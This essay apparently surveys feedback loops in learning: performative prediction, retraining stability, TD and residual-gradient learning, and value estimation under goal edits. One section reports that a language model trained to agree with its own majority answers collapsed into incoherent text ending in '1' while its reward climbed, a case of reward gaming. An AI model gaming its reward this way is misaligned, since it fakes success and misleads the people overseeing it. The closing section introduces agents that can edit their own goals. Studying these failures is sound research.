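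A sharp kink in the loss has a similar effect even if the loss is strongly convex. Take C·max(−1, yθ) + (α/2)(θ − 1)² with a very large C, and again let y = Lθ. A refit chooses the θ closest to 1 that makes yθ no greater than −1, which puts it exactly on the kink at θ = −1/y. With L = 0.1, a predictor of 2 produces y = 0.2, and the refit gives −5. A predictor of −5 produces y = −0.5, and the next refit gives 2 again.

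Finally, the data may respond too strongly to the prediction. Suppose the loss is squared error and the outcome is 1 + Lθ, where θ is the prediction. If L = 1, every refit adds 1 to θ and no stable point exists. If L = 2, there is a stable point at −1, but a predictor that starts at 0 moves to 1, 3, 7 and then 15, getting further from −1 each time.

An estimate of a probability cannot run off to infinity, but it can still fail to settle. Imagine a team so prone to complacency that g(v) = 1.1 − 1.2v, with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 as 1. The fixed point is again 0.5. Retraining from 0.6 gives

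0.6, 0.38, 0.644, 0.327, 0.707, 0.251, 0.799, 0.142, 0.930, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

Each refit moves the estimate to the other side of 0.5, 1.2 times as far away as before, until it reaches the limits and alternates between them. An estimate of 0.5 would be correct throughout, and the developers' first guess was only 0.1 away from it. Once the cycle begins, every new version is as wrong as possible about the projects people use it for.

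If strong feedback reinforces the estimate instead of reversing it, retraining may well converge, but the starting point determines which fixed point it reaches. In the bank run, any first forecast below 0.6 leads to the self-consistent forecast of 0.1, and any above 0.6 leads to 0.9. A forecast of 0.6 is also self-consistent, but retraining stays there only if it starts exactly there.

### A stable estimate can have the highest risk

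Even where retraining works perfectly, it may lead to a predictor with a high performative risk. For a yes-or-no outcome under squared loss, the risk has two parts:

PR(v) = g(v)(1 − g(v)) + (g(v) − v)².

The first part is the variance of the outcome, which remains even if the estimate is exactly right. The second is the squared error of the estimate. With g(v) = 0.2 + 0.6v, the sum is

PR(v) = 0.20 + 0.20v − 0.20v².

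| Estimate v | Probability of success | Variance of the outcome | Squared error | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The self-consistent estimate of 0.5 has the highest performative risk. An estimate of 0 is wrong by 0.2, but it discourages the team and four projects in five fail, and outcomes that are mostly the same are easier to predict. An estimate of 1 has the same risk as an estimate of 0, because it makes most projects succeed. Training that directly lowered performative risk would therefore push the estimate away from the correct value, towards 0 or 1.

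If the fixed point is 0.5 and g has slope s, the risk of an estimate v is 0.25 + (1 − 2s)(v − 0.5)². When s is below one half, the stable estimate is also the optimal one. This includes negative feedback, as with a mildly complacent team. When s is between one half and 1, retraining still converges, but to the estimate with the highest risk.

That agreement depends on the fixed point being exactly 0.5, where the outcome is most uncertain. Perdomo and colleagues give a less symmetrical example, a biased coin whose bias grows with the forecast. Suppose that a visible mark raises the probability of heads to 0.7, and that a forecast of 0.5 + θ raises it by a further 0.2θ. The stable forecast is 0.75, which exactly matches the resulting probability of heads. The optimal forecast is about 0.83, although the coin then comes up heads only about 77 per cent of the time. The higher forecast overstates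 the probability, but it also makes the outcome easier to predict, which slightly more than compensates.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal predictors are at most 2KL/α apart, where K is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. Weak feedback therefore guarantees that the two are close. In the project example, K is 1 and the actual distance is 0.5. The bound is 0.6, which is too large to be useful on a scale from 0 to 1.

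The gap disappears if the target is noiseless. Suppose the estimator predicts the share of a project's milestones that the team completes, and this share is always exactly g(v) = 0.2 + 0.6v. The target then has no variance, so the risk is just (g(v) − v)², which is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. Every fixed point is therefore optimal. Adding noise of a constant size wouldn't change this, because it would raise the risk of every estimate by the same amount. The gap arises only when the noise depends on the estimate, as it always does for yes-or-no outcomes, because their probability determines their variance.

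### Just above the threshold

If retraining fails when ρ exceeds 1, probably no other method can find the stable point efficiently in every case. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding it becomes PPAD-complete almost as soon as ρ passes 1.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though finding one may take very long. A typical example involves a huge network of one-way streets in which every junction has at most one street leading in and at most one leading out. Given a junction where a route begins, the task is to find a junction where some route ends, or another where one begins. Such a junction must exist because the network is finite and the route cannot run back into itself, but following the route to its end may mean passing through exponentially many junctions. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to this class and an efficient method for it would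 yield efficient methods for the whole class. Computing Nash equilibria is also PPAD-complete.

The reduction by Anagnostides and colleagues, described in the previous section, builds a map T with hard-to-find fixed points into the reaction function g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x). With the loss ½‖x − z‖², where the data point z equals g(x), a refit replaces x with g(x), which moves it by λ times the distance from x to T(x). If a refit moves x by at most ε, then T moves x by at most ε/λ, so finding a nearly stable predictor also gives an approximate fixed point of T.

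This calculation also explains why precision matters. A smaller λ brings ρ closer to 1, but a given ε then provides less information about T, so the problem stays hard only if the predictor has to be more nearly stable. Anagnostides and colleagues prove hardness for ρ up to about 1 + ε/0.0147 when the data respond linearly to the parameters and each parameter must lie between 0 and 1. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 1.07. Linear algebra would solve the linear case if the parameters were unrestricted, so the difficulty lies in working out which parameters end up at 0 or 1.

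Some methods still work when ρ is 1 or slightly above it. At ρ = 1, Halpern iteration finds an approximately stable predictor in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε. It averages each refit with the original starting point, giving the starting point less weight each time. For g(v) = 1 − v and a starting point of 0.2, plain retraining never settles, while Halpern iteration gives 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.44, 0.5, 0.457, .... Related methods still work when ρ exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to ε, and they run in time polynomial in 1/ε. Anagnostides and colleagues add a method based on the ellipsoid algorithm, which repeatedly cuts away part of the region where a solution could lie. Its running time grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, but ρ may exceed 1 only by an amount of order ε⁴.

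Adding a penalty to the loss can also make retraining converge, because it raises α and so lowers ρ. For the very complacent team, the loss (y − v)² + 0.3v² has α = 2.6 and reduces ρ from 1.2 to about 0.92. The estimate then stops oscillating and settles at 0.44, but this is wrong, because projects with that estimate succeed about 57 per cent of the time. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this kind of regularization can remove the equilibria that made the problem worth solving.

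### Mixtures of predictors

As the previous section noted, this hardness result applies to a single fixed predictor, and the efficient method for learning calibrated forecasts avoids it by randomising. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that stable mixtures of predictors are easy to find, whatever the distribution map. A mixture is stable if no single predictor would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces.

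Their proof starts from no-regret learning. In each round t, the learner chooses a predictor θₜ, sees a data point and incurs a loss. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight. As in the calibration proof, some algorithms keep the regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds T, even if each data point depends on the predictor chosen in that round. If the data in each round come from D(θₜ), the uniform mixture of all T predictors is therefore stable to within the regret divided by T, on average over the random draws of the data.

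When the loss is strongly convex, retraining becomes a no-regret algorithm if each round refits to all the data so far instead of only the latest. For squared loss on outcomes between 0 and 1, the mixture is then stable to within (log T + 1)/T after T rounds, which is about 0.008 after a thousand rounds.

Suppose, for example, that the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most one half, and 0 if it is higher. No single prediction is stable, and ordinary retraining alternates between 0 and 1. Refitting to the whole history gives

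0, 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.571, …

The predictions cluster around one half, and the average outcome is also about one half. No fixed prediction would have done noticeably better on the accumulated record, so the mixture of predictions is nearly stable. But the outcome is always 1 after a prediction of 0.5 and always 0 after a prediction of 0.571. Each prediction is therefore wrong by about one half every time, and the predictions look accurate only when the outcomes are pooled.

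The theorem suits a value estimator better than Perdomo's 2025 result on calibration does, because it allows the predictor to influence which cases come up as well as their outcomes. It therefore covers an agent whose estimates lead it into different situations, provided that the loss is convex in the parameters and the agent actually draws a stored version at random. But it compares the mixture with other predictors only on the data that the mixture produced, and a predictor with better consequences might score badly on those data.

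Storing a thousand versions also means having launched each of them. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, observe that a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to launch a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their algorithm needs roughly d log(1/ε) launches for d parameters and a tolerance of ε, while earlier methods needed a number polynomial in 1/ε. For small ε, no method can succeed with far fewer launches. Each launch rules out some of the possible solutions, and the algorithm later computes the weights of the mixture from the recorded data.

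The same work shows that if ρ ≤ 1 and the loss is strongly convex, averaging the parameters of all the predictors in the mixture gives a single predictor that is approximately stable. This includes ρ = 1, where ordinary retraining can fail. Averaging fails in the threshold example, where the average is close to one half and no single prediction is stable. When the loss is not convex, even mixtures can fail. Farina and Perdomo construct a case in which some single predictor always beats the mixture by at least 0.25.

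### Older data and unaffected data

Developers who want a single predictor can also make plain retraining converge more often by changing the data they use. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, study refits to a combination of the latest dataset and earlier ones. For the very complacent team, let each refit use the last two rounds equally. From 0.6 and 0.38, the estimate continues

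0.512, 0.565, 0.454, 0.489, 0.534, 0.486, …

and closes in on 0.5, where ordinary retraining ended up jumping between 0 and 1. Two successive rounds err in opposite directions, and averaging them cancels much of the error. There is no such cancellation if the feedback is reinforcing. With g(v) = 1.2v − 0.1, an estimate above 0.5 produces still higher outcomes in both rounds, and averaging only slows its drift towards 1.

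Because their general theorem has to allow for both kinds of feedback, it guarantees only a modest gain. The theorem uses a ratio similar to ρ but based on another measure of sensitivity. Averaging the last two datasets raises the limit for this ratio from 1 to 2/√3, about 1.155. Khorsandi and colleagues also prove that little more can be gained. Under the original assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues, there are problems in which no combination of past datasets can shrink the error to less than ρ/2 times its previous value per round, compared with ρ times for ordinary retraining. In the credit-scoring simulation by Khorsandi and colleagues, using two datasets instead of one nearly halved the early change in a model's loss when applicants reacted to it. Each further dataset helped less.

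Data that the predictor cannot influence also help retraining converge. Lee and Zrnic (2026) prove in *Partially Performative Prediction* that if a fraction a of the data comes from such a source, the contraction factor falls from ρ to (1 − a)ρ. If a quarter of the complacent team's records came from projects whose staff never saw the estimate, the factor would be 0.9 and retraining would converge. But the resulting estimate fits the combined records, so it can be wrong for the projects it influences. If the unaffected projects succeed 90 per cent of the time, the estimate settles at about 0.55, while the projects it influences succeed only 44 per cent of the time.

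### Neural networks

Requiring the loss to be strongly convex in the parameters rules out neural networks. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) instead require strong convexity in the predictions, since people respond to a model's predictions rather than its weights. The squared loss meets this requirement for any network. Repeated risk minimization then converges if the slope of the loss is bounded and small changes in the predictions cause only small changes in the data. The final predictions are unique, though many settings of the weights may produce them.

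In return, their theorem requires a stricter measure of change in the data, the χ² divergence, which is infinite if one predictor makes possible something that another makes impossible. The earth mover's distance would not be enough, as they show with an example in which retraining alternates between two models forever. The stricter condition excludes an agent that always takes the option with the highest estimated value, because a tiny change in the estimates can switch which option it takes and so replace one set of experiences with another. An agent that chose at random, with probabilities that varied smoothly with the options' estimated values, would be more likely to meet the condition. The theorem also assumes that every refit finds the best available fit, which training a large network does not guarantee.

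### Worlds with memory

All the results on single predictors so far assume that the world responds only to the current predictor, not to earlier ones. In practice, a team that has heard for years that its projects will fail may not recover as soon as the estimate improves. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let each new distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the predictor. A stable point is then a pair of a distribution and a predictor, where the distribution stays the same while the predictor is in use and the predictor is the best fit to that distribution.

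Memory can prevent retraining from converging. If the outcome is 1 + 0.6θ, where θ is the prediction, retraining from 1 gives 1.6, 1.96, 2.18 and so on, towards 2.5. If the previous outcome d matters as much as the prediction, the next outcome is 1 + 0.6d + 0.6θ. Retraining sets θ equal to d, so each outcome is 1 + 1.2d, and the sequence from 1 becomes 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and grows without limit. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges when L(1 + β/α) < 1, provided the new distribution changes by at most L times the sum of the changes in the old distribution and the predictor. For squared loss this condition is L < 1/2, whereas L < 1 suffices without memory.

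In this example, waiting for the world to settle before each refit makes things worse. If the prediction stays at θ, the outcome eventually settles at 2.5 + 1.5θ, so the long-run response is steeper than the immediate one. Where the conditions for convergence do hold, Brown and colleagues show that waiting is unnecessary, and they guarantee faster convergence for immediate retraining than for delayed retraining. Waiting can help if some groups react late, as when applicants from poorer backgrounds take longer to adjust to new admission criteria. If the developers refit too early, they fit the new model to a population in which some people are still responding to an old one.

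Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to worlds with any kind of memory, but the conclusion is weaker. A no-regret algorithm produces a sequence of predictors whose average loss is close to that of the best fixed predictor on the same data. The predictors and the world may never stabilize. If early pessimism has permanently discouraged the team, the predictors can still meet this standard by accurately predicting failure from then on, because the comparison doesn't include what would have happened under a more hopeful first estimate.

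## Value learning that uses its own estimates as targets

If an estimator is retrained only on outcomes, it can't learn from a two-year project until the project ends. Bootstrapping avoids this delay by using a target that contains one of the estimator's own later outputs. Suppose the estimator gives the project a value of 0.5 in January and, after a good month, 0.6 in February. The February estimate already reflects what happened that month, so training can immediately move the estimate for the January situation towards 0.6.

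### The Bellman equation

Bootstrapping works because every return contains another return. The agent receives the next reward R and then everything that follows, so G = R + γG′, where G′ is the return from the next situation s′. Averaging both sides gives the Bellman equation:

V_π(s) = E_π[R + γV_π(s′) | s].

If we put any table of estimates V on the right-hand side in place of V_π, we get a table of targets. The true values are a fixed point of this operation. If the entries of two tables differ by at most d, their targets differ by at most γd, because the rewards are the same and the averages of later entries differ by at most d. When γ is below 1, the operation is therefore a contraction, so the true values are its only fixed point, and repeating it from any starting table converges to them.

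An agent that doesn't know its environment can't compute the average, but each step it takes provides a sample. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, moves the old entry part of the way towards that sample:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves, and the quantity in brackets is the TD error. The noughts-and-crosses program uses this update without discounting and receives no reward until the game ends.

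The smallest example is a single situation that leads back to itself and pays a reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman equation is v = 1 + 0.9v, so v = 10. This is also the true return, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …. With α = 1, an estimate that starts at 0 becomes 1, then 1.9, 2.71 and 3.44, and each update removes a tenth of the remaining error.

Now let the reward be 0 and the discount factor 1. The equation becomes v = v, which every number satisfies. The true return is 0, because no reward ever arrives, but an estimate of 7 or −300 has a TD error of zero and never changes. In the earlier project example, a self-consistent estimate had to be accurate, because its target was the project's actual chance of success. With bootstrapping, self-consistency means only that the estimates agree with one another and with the observed rewards, so they can be wrong if those rewards don't determine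 them.

A discount factor below 1 or a guaranteed ending can constrain the estimates. Noughts and crosses, for example, needs no discount because every game finishes and the rules determine who has won. A discount factor close to 1 constrains the estimates only weakly. If the agent overstates the reward in the loop by 0.01, the estimate is 0.1 too high at γ = 0.9 and 1 too high at γ = 0.99. Removing 99 per cent of the initial error takes 44 updates at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

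Even when the fixed point is unique, its usefulness for choosing actions depends on the rewards. If the reward is 0 everywhere and γ is below 1, the only self-consistent value table is 0 everywhere, which gives the agent no reason to prefer any action. Byrnes similarly argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that MuZero would emit random outputs forever if its reward function always returned 0.

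### Moving the estimate or moving the target

The TD update looks like gradient descent on half the squared TD error, δ²/2, where δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s). But V(s′) comes from the same estimator, so it also depends on the parameters θ, and the update ignores this. It treats the target as a constant:

θ ← θ + αδ∇V(s).

For this reason researchers call it a semi-gradient method. Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, proposed following the full gradient instead:

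θ ← θ + αδ[∇V(s) − γ∇V(s′)].

If the earlier estimate is lower than its target, this residual-gradient update raises the estimate and also lowers the target. In the loop with reward 1, the target is computed from v, the same estimate that is being updated. Raising v by 1 raises the target by 0.9 and closes the gap by only 0.1, so the residual-gradient update is a tenth of the size of the ordinary one. Both updates converge to v = 10. In the loop with reward 0 and no discount, neither update changes v because the target always equals v.

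Chance makes a bigger difference. Suppose that situation A leads with equal probability to B, which always gives a reward of 1, or to C, which always gives 0, and that the episode then ends. Without discounting, the ordinary update finds the correct values, 1 for B, 0 for C and 0.5 for A. The squared TD errors add up to 0.25 per episode, all from the unpredictable step out of A. The residual-gradient update settles on 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C, with A still at 0.5. Each step then has a squared error of 0.0625, for a total of 0.125. The method halves its loss by valuing B below the reward it always gives and C above it.

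This closely resembles the split between performatively stable and performatively optimal predictors. The ordinary update treats the target as fixed, so it looks for a stable point. The residual-gradient update accounts for how the parameters change the target, and reduces its error by making the target easier to predict. As with those predictors, the conflict disappears when the target has no noise. If A always led to B, both methods would find the correct values.

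The analogy fails because the targets move for different reasons. Charging a higher interest rate makes default more likely, so the bank's predictor gets a lower loss by changing the world. Lowering the estimate for B doesn't change B, and reduces the loss only by shifting the training target. Developers also seldom know how people will respond to a new predictor, whereas the residual-gradient method can calculate exactly how its target depends on θ, because the same formula produces both the estimate and the target. Even so, its full gradient leaves out part of the feedback, because it ignores how the estimates affect the agent's actions.

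Two independent samples of what follows A would remove the bias, but an agent acting in the real world usually gets only one. The residual-gradient method is still more stable, however. Suppose the estimator has one parameter w and values two situations at w and 2w. The first situation leads to the second, there is never any reward, and γ = 0.9, so the correct value of w is 0. An ordinary update on the step between them compares w with a target of 1.8w, so it increases w by 0.8αw and makes the error grow. The residual-gradient update reduces w by 0.64αw.

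How well the ordinary update works here depends on the data. If the situation valued at 2w leads back to itself, an update there reduces w by 0.4αw, and more than two such updates for each harmful one bring w down to zero. An agent that follows its own policy spends nearly all its time in that loop and learns correctly, but an agent that learns from somebody else's records may see mainly the harmful step, in which case w diverges. Baird gave a well-known example of such divergence. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) points out that it can happen even if the policy under evaluation and the policy that generates the data both stay fixed.

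*Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that residual-gradient methods are guaranteed to converge under mild conditions, though perhaps only to a local minimum, and that semi-gradient methods have had great success without such a guarantee. One semi-gradient method is DQN (deep Q-network), a DeepMind program that reached human-level play on Atari video games. To steady training, DQN fits its estimator to targets computed from a frozen copy, called the target network. After many updates, it copies the estimator's current parameters into the target network and repeats the process.

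This is repeated risk minimization in which the data include the estimator's own output. In the loop with reward 1, complete rounds give the sequence 0, 1, 1.9, 2.71, …. Freezing the copy keeps the target constant during a round, but it doesn't change the fixed points or guarantee that the rounds converge. For example, if the records contain only the step from w to 2w, each complete round multiplies w by 1.8.

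### When the estimates choose the data

An agent that uses its estimates to act has a second feedback loop, because the estimates affect its policy and therefore its data. To compare actions, it usually learns an estimate q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in situation s. SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) uses the target R + γq(s′, a′), where s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the agent takes there. Q-learning uses R + γ max q(s′, a), which takes the highest estimate for any action in s′, whichever action the agent takes. SARSA therefore learns the value of the agent's current behaviour, including any exploratory actions, while Q-learning learns the value of always choosing the action with the highest estimate.

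Q-learning converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps a separate estimate for every combination of situation and action and keeps trying all of them. SARSA does too if the agent also gradually reduces its experimentation to zero at a suitable rate. But an agent that stops experimenting too early can keep an estimate that is too low, because it never takes the action that would correct it.

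Large problems have too many states to store a separate value estimate for each, so correcting one estimate also changes others. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives three small examples of what can happen as a result. The agent starts at A and goes either left, through B and D, or right, through C and E. Going right is always better, with a return of 2 rather than 0. But the estimator has one shared value for B and E, and another for C and D. In each round, the agent fits these values to the states it visits, then chooses whichever of B and C has the higher estimate.

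| Example | True values of B and D (left) | True values of C and E (right) | Estimates of B and C after going left | Estimates of B and C after going right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 0, 1 | 3, 2 | The agent changes sides every round |
| Two fixed points | 0, −1 | 2, −1 | 0, −1 | −1, 2 | The agent stays on its current side |
| Worst case | 0, −1 | 2, 3 | 0, −1 | 3, 2 | The agent always ends up going left |

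In the worst case, an agent that goes right correctly learns that E is worth 3. Because B shares E's number, B also appears to be worth 3, which is more than C's 2, so the agent switches to the left. There it correctly learns that D is worth −1, which lowers the estimate for C and keeps the agent on the left. The agent has settled on the worse of its two policies, but its estimates are exactly right for every situation it visits, so training has no error left to correct.

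The oscillating example has no fixed point as long as the agent always takes the option with the higher estimate. *On the existence of fixed points for approximate value iteration* (de Farias and van Roy, 2001) proves that approximate value iteration can lack a fixed point in general, and that a suitable class of randomised policies guarantees at least one. In the example, an agent that goes right half the time assigns 1.5 to both groups, because 1.5 is the average of 0 and 3 and also of 2 and 1. The equal estimates give it no reason to stop choosing at random. The estimates for B and C are still wrong, since their true values are 0 and 2.

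Young and Sutton ran three learning algorithms on the examples, 30 times each. On the oscillating example, Q-learning kept switching policies, while two methods with smoothly varying policies settled on a random mixture. On the worst-case example, all three ended up with the inferior policy, though Q-learning first moved towards the better one. They then trained DQN agents on similar problems. Networks with four hidden units learned to perform well on all of them. With only two hidden units, 23 of 30 runs on the worst-case problem settled on the inferior policy, and the other seven kept switching. Extra capacity evidently helps, but an agent in a world much larger than its network will always have to share parameters between situations.

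Van Roy's *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration* studies estimators that give one number to each group of situations, and proves bounds on how much a policy at a fixed point can lose. The bounds are better when each situation is weighted by how often the resulting policy visits it, so weighting by the agent's own visits is not simply to blame. Such bounds are loose when situations in the same group have very different values, as B and E do in the worst case. A safer alternative is to adjust the policy directly from complete observed returns, without a value estimator. The best policy the agent can represent is then always a fixed point, but the updates are much noisier.

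### How smooth the policy has to be

If a policy responds gradually to the estimates, a fixed point is guaranteed to exist, but learning may not reach it. A common choice is the softmax policy, which picks action a with probability proportional to exp(q(s, a)/τ), where τ is the temperature. The agent chooses almost at random when τ is high and nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate when τ is low. The policy's sensitivity to the estimates is proportional to 1/τ.

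If the agent evaluates each policy completely before changing it, low enough sensitivity makes the cycle a contraction, for the same reason that retraining converges when ρ < 1. Ordinary SARSA changes its policy at every step, which is harder to analyse. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, point out that earlier proofs that SARSA converges to a single point required very low sensitivity. One of those proofs also kept the estimates within a fixed bound, and together these conditions can leave the agent choosing almost uniformly at random. Their theorem restricts the product of sensitivity and reward size, so it allows high sensitivity if the rewards are small enough, but it guarantees convergence only to a region around the fixed point.

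In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which falls inside such a region, the agent chooses between two routes, one ending in a penalty of 2 and the other in a penalty of 1. The estimator gives the intermediate states on both routes the same value, which tracks the outcome of whichever route the agent has been taking. At a temperature of 0.01, the estimates oscillated indefinitely but stayed bounded. When they cut the penalties to a tenth, the oscillations disappeared. For a softmax policy, this is equivalent to raising the temperature tenfold, because its choices depend only on the ratio q/τ.

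The theorem doesn't establish whether the policies inside the region perform well. Zhang and colleagues add that nothing was known about SARSA's long-run behaviour, even with a separate table entry for each state-action pair, when the policy depends only on the current state and uses a fixed exploration rule.

### A model and a value estimator that agree

An agent with a world model can also generate imagined experience. In the usual approach, called Dyna, the model predicts rewards and next situations, and training makes the value estimates consistent with these predictions. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, also adjusted the model to agree with the value estimates. They hoped this would let information flow more freely.

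Training a model and a value estimator to be consistent with each other can make a correct reward prediction wrong. In the loop with reward 1 and γ = 0.9, suppose the model predicts a reward r and the estimator a value v. The two are consistent whenever v = r + 0.9v, or v = 10r. The true pair (1, 10) satisfies this, but so do (0, 0) and (2, 20). If r starts at its correct value of 1 and v at 0, and training reduces the squared difference between v and r + 0.9v using the same learning rate for both, r changes much more than v. The pair ends at about r = 0.01 and v = 0.1.

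Real experience has to prevent this, so Farquhar and colleagues combined every imagined update with updates on real data. They compared three versions. The residual version changes both sides of the equation, as in the calculation above. The "direct" version holds the target fixed and changes the earlier value by adjusting the value estimator and the model's predictions of what comes next, but not the model's reward predictions. The "reverse" version holds the earlier value fixed and changes the target.

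In small random environments, the direct version learned the value of a given policy faster than Dyna, the residual version was ineffective, and the reverse version did harm. The ranking changed in a deep-learning agent that played the puzzle game Sokoban and five Atari games. Dyna consistently made this agent worse, although it had worked well in the small environments. The residual version also performed poorly, probably because the model drifted towards trivial agreement, but the reverse version helped in several of the games. With the direct version, the agent learned more from the same amount of experience in five of the six games. The direct version also gave a modest median improvement on the full set of 57 Atari games and helped in Go on a small board.

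Making the model and values agree can also spread errors between them. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the initial reward predictions, the direct version deteriorated faster than Dyna. A wrong reward damages only the values in Dyna, but in the direct version it also damages the model's predictions of what happens next, which then damage the values further. A badly initialised value estimator sometimes recovered faster with the direct version, but some starting points can lead to errors that reinforce themselves.

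### A predictor that corrections interrupt

Byrnes has proposed that the brain learns long-range predictions using a circuit with a short-term predictor, which learns to output now the signal that will arrive a fraction of a second later. Usually that signal is a copy of the predictor's own output, which Byrnes calls "defer-to-predictor mode". Occasionally, hardwired circuitry receives independent evidence and overrides the predictor by sending its own signal instead.

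One example is the production of digestive enzymes. If an animal is eating and has too few enzymes, the override increases production. If it has been producing them for a long time and no food has come, the override stops production. Between overrides, the target is a copy of the predictor's own output, so while the animal's situation stays the same, the error is zero and the predictor learns nothing. This is again the loop with reward 0 and no discount, in which any constant output is consistent. In a constant situation, the predictor therefore learns only from the overrides, and its output settles where upward and downward corrections balance. When the situation changes, the new output serves as the target for the old one, as in TD learning.

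Byrnes applies the same idea to a story told by the psychiatrist David Burns. As a schoolboy, Burns stood terrified at the top of a tall ladder for about fifteen minutes, until the fear suddenly vanished for good. Byrnes suggests that the boy's brain had been accepting its own prediction of danger until an innate circuit overruled it. Byrnes admits that this is speculative and that there is no conclusive proof that the circuit exists.

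Such a predictor learns to expect the next correction, while a standard value estimator predicts the sum of all future rewards. This is because an override replaces the predictor's output instead of being added to it. In a game such as Go, where the only reward is the final result, the two predictions are the same. Byrnes thinks replacement fits people better, because a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20.

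A reader objected that a constant output matches its own delayed copy, but so does any signal that repeats every 0.3 seconds if the delay is 0.3 seconds. Byrnes replied that a predictor with unchanging inputs and slowly changing parameters has to keep producing the same output, which seems right for the simple circuit he describes. A more serious limitation is that overrides come only when the hardwired circuitry detects something, so an output that never triggers one can stay wrong indefinitely.

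### A language model rewarded for agreeing with itself

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a language model is trained with no overrides. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, without showing it any correct answers. At each step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each. Its most common answer to each problem served as the estimate of the correct one, and an attempt earned a reward of 1 if it matched that answer and 0 if it didn't.

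At first this worked well, because the majority answer from 32 attempts is right more often than a single attempt, so the model can learn from the vote. At its peak, the model's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems outside the training data was about double its accuracy before training. On two of the three training sets, the result was comparable to training with the correct answers.

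On the third and harder set, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, the self-trained model's accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on correct answers continued to improve. The self-trained model's reward rose sharply just as its accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, it responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1. Since all its attempts agreed, it received almost the maximum reward.

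Suppose the model gives a certain wrong answer to a problem 60 per cent of the time and the right one 40 per cent. The wrong answer usually wins the vote, so training makes it more common, and it then wins more often. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. Any answer that the model always gives is therefore a fixed point. The model can also get the full reward by giving the same answer to every problem, which can be easier to learn than the mathematics when the problems are hard.

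Shafayat and colleagues found that training was much more stable when the original model's majority answers served as labels throughout, like a target network that never updates. Training can't correct wrong labels in this setup, but it can't make them worse either, and accuracy was comparable to the peak reached with constantly changing labels. Restricting training to the easiest third of DAPO also prevented the collapse, at least for three passes through the data. Another remedy was to stop training at peak accuracy, which can be identified using a small set of problems with known answers. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on the full DAPO set.

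The damage is sometimes only partial. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models that collapsed in mathematics under majority voting did about as well on coding and general-knowledge tests as before. Their reasoning stayed largely intact, but they inserted the same sort of consistent, wrong final answer. Rewarding a model for its own confidence instead concentrated its output on a very small set of words and symbols.

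Later work confirms that the problem isn't limited to one model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), every model tested except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B eventually failed when rewarded for agreement or confidence. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B remained stable with majority voting but collapsed after about 200 steps when trained on confidence. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers an explanation of when majority votes can replace verified answers, but describes the question of when training works without correct answers as unsettled.

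## Forecasting value when the estimator or its goal will be edited

The estimators in the last three sections kept changing, but the standard for judging them stayed the same. A project succeeded or failed, and an answer was right or wrong, however the estimator had changed. An edit to the goal changes the standard too. If someone gives an agent a new goal in June, an estimate it made in January can't match both the old goal's score for the outcome and the new one's. The edit also changes what the agent does from June onwards, and therefore the outcome.

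### Three ways to score a future that contains an edit

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) compares three value functions for an agent that can edit itself. With each action, the agent both does something in the world and chooses its next goal. It can always keep its present goal. A goal is a utility function u that scores each history of actions and observations between 0 and 1.

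Let uₜ be the agent's goal at time t, h the history so far and h′ the history one step later. Let π be the policy under evaluation and πₜ₊₁ the policy the agent will actually follow after the edit. The value of an action a is then one of the following:

- hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γV(h′; π)]
- ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γV(h′; π)]
- realistic: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γV(h′; πₜ₊₁)]

V is the value of continuing from h′, computed by the same rule. The hedonistic function scores each step by whatever goal the agent has just adopted. The ignorant function scores the whole future by the present goal, on the assumption that the agent's behaviour won't change. The realistic function also uses the present goal, but with a prediction of what the edited agent will do.

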